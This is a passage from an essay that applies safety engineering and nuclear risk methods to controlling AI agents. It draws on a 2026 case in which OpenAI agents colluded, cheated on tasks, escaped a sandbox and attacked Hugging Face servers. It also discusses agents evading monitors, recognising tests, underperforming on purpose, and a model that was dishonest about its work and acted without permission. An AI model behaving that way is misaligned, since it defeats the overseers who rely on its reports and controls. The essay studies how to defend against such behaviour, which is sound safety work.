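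Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous but think he gave up too soon, because the only remedy he seriously considered was adding backups. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, separate parts that don't need to interact, or limit the damage without knowing what will cause it. A ship carries lifeboats although nobody has predicted every way it might sink. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a network connection that staff can cut, which would help whether an agent had misread its instructions or was trying to escape.

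Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) sorts causes into three levels. The lowest contains the events themselves, the middle contains the conditions that directly produced them, such as a bad valve or a software flaw, and the highest contains systemic causes, such as complacency, production pressure and poor handling of change. In the July intrusion, the commands that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers belong to the lowest level, and the impossible tasks, the shared package server and the agents' own tendencies belong to the middle one. The highest would include how OpenAI trained its models and how it passed on warnings. A learned tendency can therefore fit into Leveson's scheme as a condition that better control of training might have prevented.

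Leveson's account of software is harder to apply to a trained model. She holds that software rarely fails and usually causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation they had misunderstood. An AI agent that breaks into another company hasn't done what its developers intended, nor has it worn out or malfunctioned like a valve. STAMP can still treat the agent's behaviour as something for the organization to constrain. But investigators won't find the fault by the usual step of looking for a mistaken requirement, because the agent wasn't carrying out a requirement that anyone wrote.

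Leveson's most practical idea for AI companies may be to monitor assumptions. She observes that most accidents follow a change in something the designers took for granted, and that familiar indicators can miss it. Chemical companies count leaks, but she says leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades. She suggests listing the assumptions that safety depends on and watching for the first sign that one has become false. OpenAI's containment depended on agents being unable to reach the internet or use the package server to talk to each other. If staff had written this down, the discovery of the first message board would have shown them that a safety assumption had failed, even though the board had done no damage yet.

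People can describe any disaster afterwards as a failure to enforce some constraint, so STAMP is useful only if people who apply it beforehand find hazards they would otherwise have missed. Leveson says scientific comparisons between STAMP and the older methods are only beginning.

### A hazard analysis of an AI agent

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to apply STAMP before an accident. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried it on an imagined AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent can read and write the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy.

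The analysis begins with the losses the company wants to avoid, and Mylius concentrates on the theft of intellectual property. He then names a hazard, which is a state of the system that could lead to the loss. Here the hazard is the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, so the constraint is that the agent must not do this.

The next step is to draw the control structure, with every controller, command and line of feedback. The diagram includes the agent's users, a weaker AI model that monitors the agent, a person who audits suspicious work and the team that runs the safeguards. That team's commands include shutting the agent down.

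In the third step of STPA, the analyst asks how each command could become unsafe. Asking the same questions about every command keeps the analyst from considering only the obvious mistake.

| Way a command can be unsafe | Example for the shutdown command |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The team does not shut the agent down when it steals data |
| Someone gives it wrongly | The team shuts the agent down although it has stolen nothing |
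| Someone gives it at the wrong time | The team delays the shutdown after an attempted theft |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The team keeps the agent shut down after dealing with the problem |

In the final step, the analyst works out why someone might make each mistake. Mylius imagines that the team notices an attempted theft but delays shutting down the agent because an important project needs it. Research managers resist the shutdown, and the security staff lack the authority to insist. The team also has a faulty process model, believing that extra monitoring will contain the agent. The agent keeps working and steals the code, and the company has set a precedent for overriding its own safety rules.

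Mylius first published this a year before OpenAI's on-call team decided to let the June run continue. OpenAI's agents had a different aim, and the team's reasons may have been different too, but he had already identified delay after an alert as a hazard in itself. His example of a shutdown of the wrong length is one that lasts too long. A shutdown that ends too soon would be easy to add, and OpenAI's experience suggests adding it, because the company resumed its evaluations too soon after taking the compromised server offline.

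It is less clear that STPA finds hazards other methods would miss. Mylius compared his results with an earlier sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same problems. He also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that, if found earlier, would probably have led them to prevent at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but the incidents had already happened, so the engineers could compare their findings with them. STPA is also qualitative, so a company can use it to identify a delayed shutdown as dangerous but not to estimate how likely one is.

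### The same method for attackers

In two of Mylius's four detailed scenarios, the agent defeats a control, once by persuading the auditor and once by using its file access in a way nobody expected. He was able to use the same method for these as for the other two. Young and Leveson (2013) had already argued in *Systems thinking for safety and security* that security analysis should shift its focus from the threat to the structure that let the system become vulnerable to it.

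Safety engineers traditionally deal with accidental harm, and security specialists with deliberate harm. An organization can't choose its attackers, but it can decide which dangerous states its own system can reach, so the analysis is the same for both kinds of harm until the last step, when the analyst adds deliberate acts to the possible causes. A controller can receive false readings because a sensor broke or because an intruder tampered with them, and the resulting command will be just as dangerous. The Stuxnet malware, for example, caused the equipment controlling a set of centrifuges to speed them up when they were already running at full speed.

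In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) adds that neither is the same as reliability. An AI agent that never gives up on a task is more reliable in one sense, but not necessarily safer or more secure. OpenAI had trained the experimental model behind most of the July attack to be persistent.

This is a good answer to the claim that accident theory assumes nothing is trying to get past the defences, since Leveson's version makes no such assumption. Intent still matters for the dangers that an analysis misses, though. Suppose a company finds and closes 98 of the 100 routes to a hazardous state. An accident that strikes one route at random has a 2 percent chance of getting through. An agent that tries each route once is certain to get through eventually, and needs about 34 tries on average. Nobody claims that STPA finds every route, so the same analysis protects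 far better against chance than against search.

### When the controlled system has a model of its controller

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) uses the method to examine how people might lose control of a system that includes an advanced AI. Many of the possible causes it lists involve what the controller believes about the AI. People may wrongly think the reward they used matches what they wanted, or underestimate what the model can do because it hid an ability during testing.

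In an ordinary control loop, only the controller has a process model; a reactor, for example, doesn't model its operators. Barrett and colleagues note that an AI may form its own model of the people who control it and may then manipulate the feedback they receive. Their table of causes includes an AI that obeys commands only when they support its own goals or don't interfere with them. Feedback from such an AI would be wrong in whatever way served its goals, unlike the errors of a broken pressure gauge. A STAMP diagram can show this as another faulty line of feedback, but it can't show which readings the controller should trust.

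In the July intrusion, both OpenAI's staff and the agents held false beliefs. The staff thought their repairs had contained the agents, and the agents thought a scorer would check their transcripts. An analyst who studied only what OpenAI believed about the agents would have missed the agents' own mistake, which also drove events.

People also form views of their managers and sometimes mislead them, and organizations have long coped with that. Barrett and colleagues note that engineers have applied STPA to companies, where a chief executive controls thousands of people who collectively know far more than the executive does. They also say that AI may differ from people in its speed and in how widely it can deceive. Hochstein (2026), who works on keeping software services running, gives another reason why experience with employees may not transfer. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents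 are coming*, he argues that we can predict our colleagues fairly well, partly because an unpredictable one wouldn't last long in the job. After watching OpenAI's talk about the July incident, he concluded that AI agents pursue ordinary goals in ways no person would expect.

Hochstein worries about companies that put AI agents in charge of repairing their systems. This makes the agent the controller, an arrangement Barrett and colleagues left out of their study. Hochstein expects an agent will eventually face a problem it can't solve and make it worse by repeatedly trying to fix it. The engineers who step in will then have to understand the original fault and the agent's changes together, perhaps while the agent is still making more.

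Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not address alignment, and that nobody knows whether it would work for AI with general human-level ability or beyond. They think that if such a system turned out to be uncontrollable, the analysis could still be useful by showing designers that they should not build it. Perrow gave much the same advice about some of the technologies he studied.

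### What high reliability requires

Dulac and colleagues doubt that AI companies can easily apply the lessons of high-reliability organizations. They quote Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, two leading researchers in the field, who wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". La Porte and Consolini also described relatively stable technical processes that staff had come to understand very well.

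| Condition | Organizations the researchers studied | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Deep technical knowledge | Nearly complete | Missing for the model, but possible for much of the software around it |
| Stable technology | Only a few major changes in about 75 years of aircraft carriers | Missing, since companies replace their leading models within months |
| Little conflict between safety and other goals | Peacetime carriers could cancel flights in bad weather | Mostly missing, since delay can cost customers and revenue |
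| Time to stop and think | Controllers keep aircraft well apart | Present in most testing and training, but weaker once customers depend on a model |
| Authority to halt work | Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing | Companies could grant it at once |

AI developers resemble NASA more than the Navy on the first two conditions. Dulac and colleagues report that the space shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and that at any time it was flying with over 3,000 waivers for problems engineers had not fully resolved. They say most high-risk systems would have to shut down if organizations had to remove all such uncertainty first.

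They may overstate their case that the school studied only simple systems. They list aircraft carriers, air traffic control, the electricity grid and firefighting, but Dietterich includes nuclear plants, which Perrow placed among the most complex and tightly coupled systems. Still, reactor staff work with a design that changes slowly and physics that engineers understand. Nobody has shown that the habits the school describes are enough for an organization without a stable design and well-understood physics.

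Some of the habits don't depend on knowing how a model works. Dulac and colleagues observe that the lowest-ranking sailors can stop a landing but can't order one. This is safe because aborting a landing usually does little harm. Pausing most AI evaluations would also do little harm, so a company could let any engineer pause one without permission. If OpenAI had worked this way, one worried person could have stopped the June run. Letting anyone restart a run would be riskier, because a person acting alone might not know what others had discovered.

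AI developers also have an advantage over aircraft carrier crews, who can't replay a bad landing with different equipment. Developers can record what an agent does, put the same model back into a similar situation and change one safeguard at a time, as OpenAI did after the intrusion. Regular experiments of this kind could make up for some of the missing knowledge, although a company would learn most about situations it had already thought to recreate.

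Backups are a weaker part of the prescription because, as Dulac and colleagues point out, they can encourage risk-taking. NASA's managers approved the Challenger launch partly because each joint had a second rubber seal, but the first seal's failure led the second to fail. A company that releases a model it has doubts about because a second model is monitoring it could make the same mistake.

### Explaining the company and explaining the model

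Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need to explain an agent's behaviour. They look for causes in how developers built and trained the system, the circumstances of the task, and the agent's own errors of observation, understanding or decision. They want developers to keep activity logs, documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and to give investigators access on request. Public incident databases seldom include such material, especially an agent's written reasoning.

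One example is an update to GPT-4o, released by OpenAI on April 25, 2025, that made the model flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI suspected several changes, including a new use of user feedback. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have caused the flattery. This is close to Perrow's idea of harmless events that interact, except that the interaction took place in training, and even OpenAI could only guess how it worked.

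Accident theory would help investigate other parts of such a case. An investigator could ask who tested the update, whether anyone objected and what pressure there was to release it. Barkett's mechanisms suggest where to look, and a STAMP diagram would show who could have stopped the release. The answers would be useful even if nobody ever learned why those training changes produced flattery.

The same questions apply to the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face intrusion. Structural secrecy plausibly explains why the leaders of the incident response did not know about the message board, but it doesn't explain why the agents worked together to cheat. A company with the same weaknesses and a different model might have spent a lot of money that night without an incident.

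Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes traced the decisions at Boeing and the FAA. They also knew why the software pushed the nose down, because engineers had designed it to do so in response to a sensor reading. OpenAI's records should show why its staff let the June run continue, if the company lets outsiders see them. But its training records, which include rewards for unauthorized cooperation, don't show how much each reward contributed to what the agents did in July. To find out, researchers would have to train similar models without particular rewards and see whether the behaviour still appeared.

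## Nuclear risk assessment and safety cases applied to a misaligned model

Mylius's hazard analysis identified a delayed shutdown as dangerous but could not be used to estimate how likely one was. Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the likelihood of accidents, including ones that have never happened. British regulators also came to expect anyone who ran a nuclear plant to provide a written argument, with evidence, that the plant was safe. AI researchers and companies have borrowed both practices.

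### Event trees and fault trees

Risk analysts begin with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe or the loss of outside power, and estimate how often it happens. They then draw an event tree of the possible consequences. After a pipe bursts, for example, they ask whether the plant has electricity, whether the emergency pumps deliver water, whether sprays and filters remove radioactive material from the air, and whether the containment building holds. Each question splits every path in two, so four questions give up to 16 paths. Analysts remove the impossible ones, such as those in which electric pumps run without electricity. To estimate the frequency of a path, they multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path.

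Some of those probabilities come from experience, because pumps and valves are common and engineers have recorded how often they fail. A whole emergency cooling system may never have failed, so analysts estimate its failure probability with a fault tree, which runs backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both draw their water through one valve. The system fails if both pumps fail or if someone has left the valve closed. If each pump fails 1 percent of the time, independently of the other, and the valve is closed 0.1 percent of the time, the chance that the system fails is about

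$$0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011.$$

The valve accounts for more than 90 percent of the total, so adding a third pump would barely help. At Three Mile Island, closed valves cut off the backup water in this way even though the pumps were running.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. Engineers often call the study WASH-1400, after its report number. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined two American reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. The team also found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused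 on.

Critics thought the estimate far too confident, and a review group concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, the core at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small leak and a series of operator actions that made the accident worse. American power reactors had by then run for a combined total of fewer than 1,000 years, so at the study's rate the chance of a core melt in that time was below 5 percent. One accident at a plant the team had not examined can't refute the estimate, but the trees were more useful for identifying possible accidents than for predicting how soon one would happen.

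### The fire at Browns Ferry

On March 22, 1975, while the team was finishing its report, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing the holes around electric cables in a wall. One of them used a candle to check for air leaks and set the foam sealant on fire. The fire spread along the cables and burned for about seven hours. It damaged more than 1,600 cables, including those that powered or controlled Unit 1's emergency cooling equipment. The plant had several emergency pumps so that no single failure could leave the core uncovered, but the fire disabled all of them. Operators kept the core under water by improvising with pumps meant for other purposes.

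A fault tree that treated the pumps as independent would have multiplied their small failure probabilities and greatly underestimated the chance of losing them all at once. The beta-factor model corrects this error. The pumps' cables ran through the same space, so the pumps could fail together even though nothing was wrong with them. Engineers could trace this dependency on the plant's drawings, and in 1980 the NRC required plants to separate redundant cables by distance or with fire barriers.

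OpenAI's shared package server was a dependency of the same kind, and anyone with a diagram of the network could have found it. No diagram shows which failures copies of a model have in common. If a monitor runs on the same model as the agent it watches, an analyst can know that the two have identical parameters and still be unable to list the situations in which both will fail.

### An event tree for an AI agent

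The July intrusion began with tasks that agents could not complete. Suppose a company's agents receive 1,000 such tasks a year. An agent escapes if it tries a forbidden route, gets past the monitoring and then gets out of the sandbox. It gets past the monitoring if the monitor misses the attempt, or if staff see the alert but let the run continue. The probabilities here are illustrative.

| Step in the tree | Assumed value | Does a failure rate exist? |
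|---|---|---|
| An agent receives an impossible task | 1,000 a year | Yes, because developers can count tasks that no model has solved |
| The agent tries a forbidden route | 5% | Only for tests, which the agent may recognize |
| The monitor misses the attempt | 10% | Only for samples of typical actions; **no rate** for actions chosen to get past it |
| Staff see an alert but let the run continue | 10% | **No rate** |
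| The sandbox lets the agent out | 1% | **No rate** for flaws that nobody has found |

Agents would try a forbidden route 50 times a year. The monitor would miss 5 of those attempts and report 45, and staff would let 4.5 of the reported ones continue. That leaves 9.5 attempts that only the sandbox could stop, and 1 percent of them would succeed. The company should therefore expect about one escape in ten years.

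If the agent searches for a way out and tries 100 different routes, each with an independent 1 percent chance of success, the sandbox fails 63 percent of the time, and the company should expect six escapes a year. If the agent also shapes its actions so that the monitor misses half of them, the figure rises to 17. The same tree gives answers that differ by a factor of more than 180, depending on values that nobody has measured.

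Nuclear analysts have handbooks of error rates for trained operators who follow written procedures. An AI company has no such record for its on-call staff, but it could start one by sending them false alerts and counting how often they stop a run. Testers can attack a sandbox and fix the flaws they find, but the company still has no rate for the flaws they miss. The agent's inclination to break rules is the hardest to measure, because the agent may break them at a different rate when it believes the work is real.

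A tree also omits any initiating event that the analysts did not imagine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures before restoring limited use. The company published this account on July 20, the day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

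### When the probability depends on the defence

Brown and Cox argued in 2011 that using probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism is, in general, unjustified. Unlike a pipe that might burst, terrorists can find out which safeguards are weak and compare their options before choosing. What they learn can change the probability of each attack, and defenders who rely on fixed estimates don't hedge against that change.

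In a simple version of the problem, a forgetful guard leaves one of a building's two doors unlocked each night, and it is equally likely to be either. A burglar tries both handles and goes in through the open door. Over many nights, an analyst correctly learns that each door is unlocked half the time and that the burglar uses each door half the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 25 percent chance of a burglary through each door, or 50 percent in all. The true figure is 100 percent, and the analyst was wrong to multiply because the burglar's choice depends on which door is open.

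Other risk analysts had suggested that intelligence staff could account for what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox replied that this "may be worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts don't. In mathematical terms, analysts can assign probabilities only to events their own information lets them distinguish, and an attacker may act on finer distinctions. The analyst in the example can't improve the estimate by thinking harder about burglars and needs someone to check the doors.

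How far Brown and Cox's argument applies to an AI model depends on how the model fails. Fixed failure rates suit blind errors, which don't respond to safeguards. They suit workarounds less well, because an agent may try another route when one is blocked, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The argument applies best to evasion, because a model that predicts what its overseers will notice is choosing its actions based on the defence.

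Counter-terrorism analysts mostly have to guess how a terrorist will react to a new defence, but a laboratory can rerun a model with a changed safeguard and measure its reaction, as OpenAI did after the intrusion. This advantage shrinks if the model can tell a trial from real work, because it would then be acting on a distinction that the people assessing it can't see, which is the situation Brown and Cox described.

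### Adapting risk assessment to AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accept much of this criticism but try to keep the method. They note that engineers can calculate the reliability of a power network from its generators, lines and transformers, while nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. They also expect an AI system's chance of failure to change over time, because the system may discover and exploit ways of failing that nobody knew about.

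Their assessors therefore estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as a factor of ten, instead of calculating exact probabilities. They work through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then assign bands to each path and write down the assumptions behind them. Applied to the event tree above, this method would give a result spread over more than two factors of ten, from which a manager would learn more than from the single figure of one escape in ten years.

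Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, compare two other proposals. In the first, Murray and colleagues (2025) choose representative scenarios and estimate how often an attack begins, how likely it is to succeed at each step and how much damage it does. Experts, some of them simulated by a language model, then estimate how much a given AI system would raise each of these figures. The second proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that influence it. Analysts can revise the network as evidence arrives, but in its standard form it can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent an attacker and a defender who keep reacting to each other.

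Both proposals have focused on people who use AI for cyberattacks and have done less for the case in which the model itself is the adversary. Workshop participants also worried that models might recognize the tests that supply the data. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified and which Browns Ferry should have discouraged. They defend the work partly because building a risk model exposes hidden assumptions and missing evidence even before the model contains any numbers. The trees in WASH-1400 had the same benefit.

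Navaie doubts that a specific numerical target makes sense for alignment. Estimating a rate requires a stable process and a known set of cases, but a capable AI system might meet an unlimited range of situations, so no finite set of tests can give a denominator for the rate. He compares safety testing with clinical trials, which also can't cover every patient but are still far better than unstructured judgement.

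### The safety case

On October 10, 1957, workers at Windscale, in the north-west of England, found fuel burning inside one of the two reactors that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. The fire released radioactive iodine, and the authorities stopped the sale of milk from farms across about 500 square kilometres. In 1959 Parliament passed a law requiring companies to have a licence to build or run a reactor, though it exempted the state authority that ran Windscale. Companies had to convince a new inspectorate that their plants were safe, and the document in which they did so came to be called a safety case. Britain later required safety cases for offshore oil platforms, after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

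A safety case puts the burden of proof on the operator. An American plant of the 1970s mainly had to meet detailed federal requirements, whereas a British operator had to explain why its own design was safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this explanation covers the system's deployment in a given context.

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim states what is true of the system, for instance that an AI agent cannot reach the internet during training. The evidence might include a network diagram and the results of a month-long test in which hired hackers failed to reach the internet. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, perhaps because the hackers were at least as skilled as the agent and had as long to try. Each step in the argument is a further claim that needs its own evidence, so a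 complete case branches much like a fault tree. Critics can therefore dispute a specific step, for example by accepting that the hackers failed but denying that they were as skilled as the agent.

Organizations can also produce a safety case without doing much thinking. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An AI company that wrote its safety case after choosing a release date could make the same mistake.

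### Safety cases at AI developers

Researchers began to adapt safety cases to AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed four kinds of argument a developer might make: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it from causing one, it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. This requirement covers more than a release review does, and the Hugging Face intrusion supports it because it took place during testing.

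The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, took up the idea in the same year. In January 2025 its researchers, working with Redwood Research, outlined a safety case for an agent that might try to steal an AI company's data. They followed it in May with an outline for models trained by debate. Anthropic also published sketches in 2024. It wrote that a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but did not name a limit or calculate a probability. In a 2025 version of its safety policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic called for an affirmative case that it had identified the risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels.

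On September 28, 2026, eight days after its agent escaped a sandbox, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways as they become more capable.

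Many of the guidelines would be familiar to an accident theorist. Several senior managers would review each safety case and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The run's managers would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The automatic pause would not have stopped the June run, because staff responded to that alert and let the run continue. The guidelines also call for written dissents in advance, a record of remaining risks and tamper-proof records of agents' actions. They cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of finished models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

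David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports, thought the company's habits were the larger problem. He left in the autumn and argued that AI developers should work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he said OpenAI didn't take enough care as it moved from launch to launch.

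By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also commits the company to training its frontier models without live internet access. At the start of December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed industry-wide standards. Their plan would require OpenAI and its competitors to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level of ability, but it leaves open who would enforce this.

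### Evidence from the system under test

Safety engineers usually begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for and stating the conditions in which it will operate. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that they then focus on harm from intended use and set adversarial use aside. It argues that applying this approach to a highly capable AI raises unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent agents work. The July intrusion illustrates one difficulty. A security engineer places the attacker outside the boundary, but OpenAI's agents were part of the system OpenAI was responsible for, and their own actions took them outside the conditions it had planned for.

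Each of Clymer's four arguments needs evidence, and a misaligned model could spoil it in a different way.

| Argument | Likely evidence | How the model could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to do serious harm | It fails at dangerous tasks | It fails on purpose |
| Safeguards would stop it | Safeguards stop other models that try to defeat them | The attacking models hold back |
| It can be trusted | It behaves well in many tests | It behaves well only in tests |
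| AI advisers judge it safe | The advisers have a good record | The advisers share its faults |

The argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm is the one developers can protect best for now, because a little training can sometimes restore an ability the model has been hiding, as it did in models that Taylor and colleagues had set up to hide theirs. The argument weakens as models become more capable, and OpenAI can no longer make it for cyberattacks.

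The UK institute's 2025 sketch relies on safeguards. Testers build a model that tries to steal data, then see whether the monitors and restrictions stop it. The sketch requires three things: the testers have elicited the model's full ability, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the trial, and the developer is cautious in predicting real-world performance from the trial. None of these requires the deployed model to be honest, which makes this the strongest reply to the problem of models recognizing tests. But full ability is hard to establish when models do the attacking. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its containment continuously, and if those models held back, the sandbox would look safer than it was. GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when OpenAI told it to, so the company has reason to use human attackers as well.

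Trust is the weakest of the arguments. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognize tests and to block a run when the figure passes a threshold. It also wants to keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to write reasoning that graders score highly. These rules are sensible, but developers can count only the recognition they detect. If they reject every model that mentions tests too often, they may end up with one that recognizes tests without mentioning it. Critch and Krueger described the same selection effect for dangerous abilities.

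Bad results on alignment tests are much easier to believe than good ones, which a misaligned model might fake. Late in September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports this in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants companies to record a misalignment incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard prevents it. A safety case that included such attempts would contain some evidence that the model had no reason to fake.

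OpenAI's three-stage plan relies most on trusting the model where that trust is hardest to justify. During training, the company relies on sandboxes and monitors because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". As models gain wider access, it expects alignment and controls built into the product to matter more. This order is practical, since an agent that books travel or repairs a customer's software can't work inside a sealed network. But the argument for releasing a model then has to rest partly on the kind of evidence that the company was unwilling to rely on during training.

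Under the December proposal, OpenAI would rely less on behaviour and set its limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next words of a text. A model would probably find this harder to fake than a test of conduct, because training pushes it towards accurate prediction from the start. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. It also measures ability, so a developer would still need other evidence about a model's aims. The criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the model. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

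## Nuclear security's methods for insiders and redundant guards

Reactor engineers rarely have to worry that the system they are assessing will distort the evidence, because a pump can't detect that it is being tested. The people who guard reactors and nuclear weapons constantly face this problem, since thieves, saboteurs and spies study the defences before they act, and some of them already work at the site. A second branch of nuclear scholarship deals with such people. Scott Sagan, whose 1993 study of the nuclear force supported Perrow, wrote much of it. It never assumed that holes in the defences line up only by chance.

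### Accidents and attackers

Nuclear regulators set one benchmark for accidents and another for attacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines the first as an imagined accident that a plant must be able to withstand without losing the equipment that protects the public. In the usual example, the sudden break of a large coolant pipe, the operator has to show that the emergency systems would still keep the core cool.

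The design basis threat describes the attackers a nuclear site must be able to withstand, including their number, skills and inside help. It has been part of the American rules since 1979, and plants must defend against it "with high assurance", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. Unlike the accident benchmark, which specifies an event, the threat benchmark specifies people and leaves them free to choose the event.

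*Purpose and scope*, a nuclear security rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes attackers who may come in one group or several, through one entrance or many, by force, stealth or deception. They have military training, automatic weapons and explosives, are willing to die, and know which equipment to destroy. Someone inside may help them passively, by giving information, or actively, by disabling alarms or joining the fight. The rule also lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs and a cyber attack.

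Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, explained in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) why this benchmark is harder to meet than it sounds. Attackers may think of something the system's designers did not, and guards have to stay alert for an event that almost never happens.

Bunn called the choice of how strong an attack operators must plan for a political decision, which balances what they must spend against the risk that society will accept. In the 1990s, American operators had to plan for three attackers and one passive insider, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Officials believed that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy and that terrorists did not want to die. On September 11, 2001, nineteen men in four teams carried out suicide attacks. The NRC required operators to plan for a stronger threat in 2003 and classified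 the details, but Bunn noted reports that this threat was still far smaller than the September 11 force.

The argument about cost continues. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed replacing many detailed security requirements with performance-based ones. Its *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* presents the change as a way to cut unnecessary burden while keeping strong protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) replied that the plan would let plant owners dramatically weaken their defences, and that its real aim was to save them money.

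An AI developer could write a design basis threat for its own model. The developer would have to decide on each thing the nuclear rule specifies.

| Attribute | Nuclear rule | Decision for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A small force, with the exact size secret | How many copies might act together |
| Skill | Military training and knowledge of the plant | How capable the model is when it tries its hardest |
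| Inside help | Passive, active or both | Whether other models, including monitors, might cooperate |
| Resolve | Willing to kill or be killed | How long the model keeps trying after failures |
| Equipment | Weapons, explosives and vehicles | Which tools, passwords and connections it can reach |

This exercise is useful because planners can prepare for a hostile model without first deciding whether the model is hostile. It would also have exposed a gap in OpenAI's preparations. The sandbox that failed in July 2026 did nothing to stop agents from finding one another, as if the threat were a single agent.

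The method breaks down for AI models because they change quickly and are hard to measure reliably. The American threat specification hardly changed between the 1970s and the 1990s, and for most of that period neither did human attackers. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a specification written for one model could be out of date before the defences were finished. Testing the model would help a developer write the specification, but if the model underperformed on purpose, the specified threat would be too weak.

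Nuclear sites have had their own trouble with tests. They hold mock battles in which attackers with laser weapons try to break in, and Bunn thought these were very valuable even though the defenders always know that a test is under way. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) recounts that managers at the company guarding the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target and how many would come. Several participants said that guards had also disabled their laser sensors so that hits would not register. The company earned top marks and $2.2 million in bonuses before an inspector exposed the practice in 2004. In April 2026, the NRC gave power plants a larger part in developing the scenarios for its own exercises, although it still reviews and approves them.

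### When extra guards reduce security

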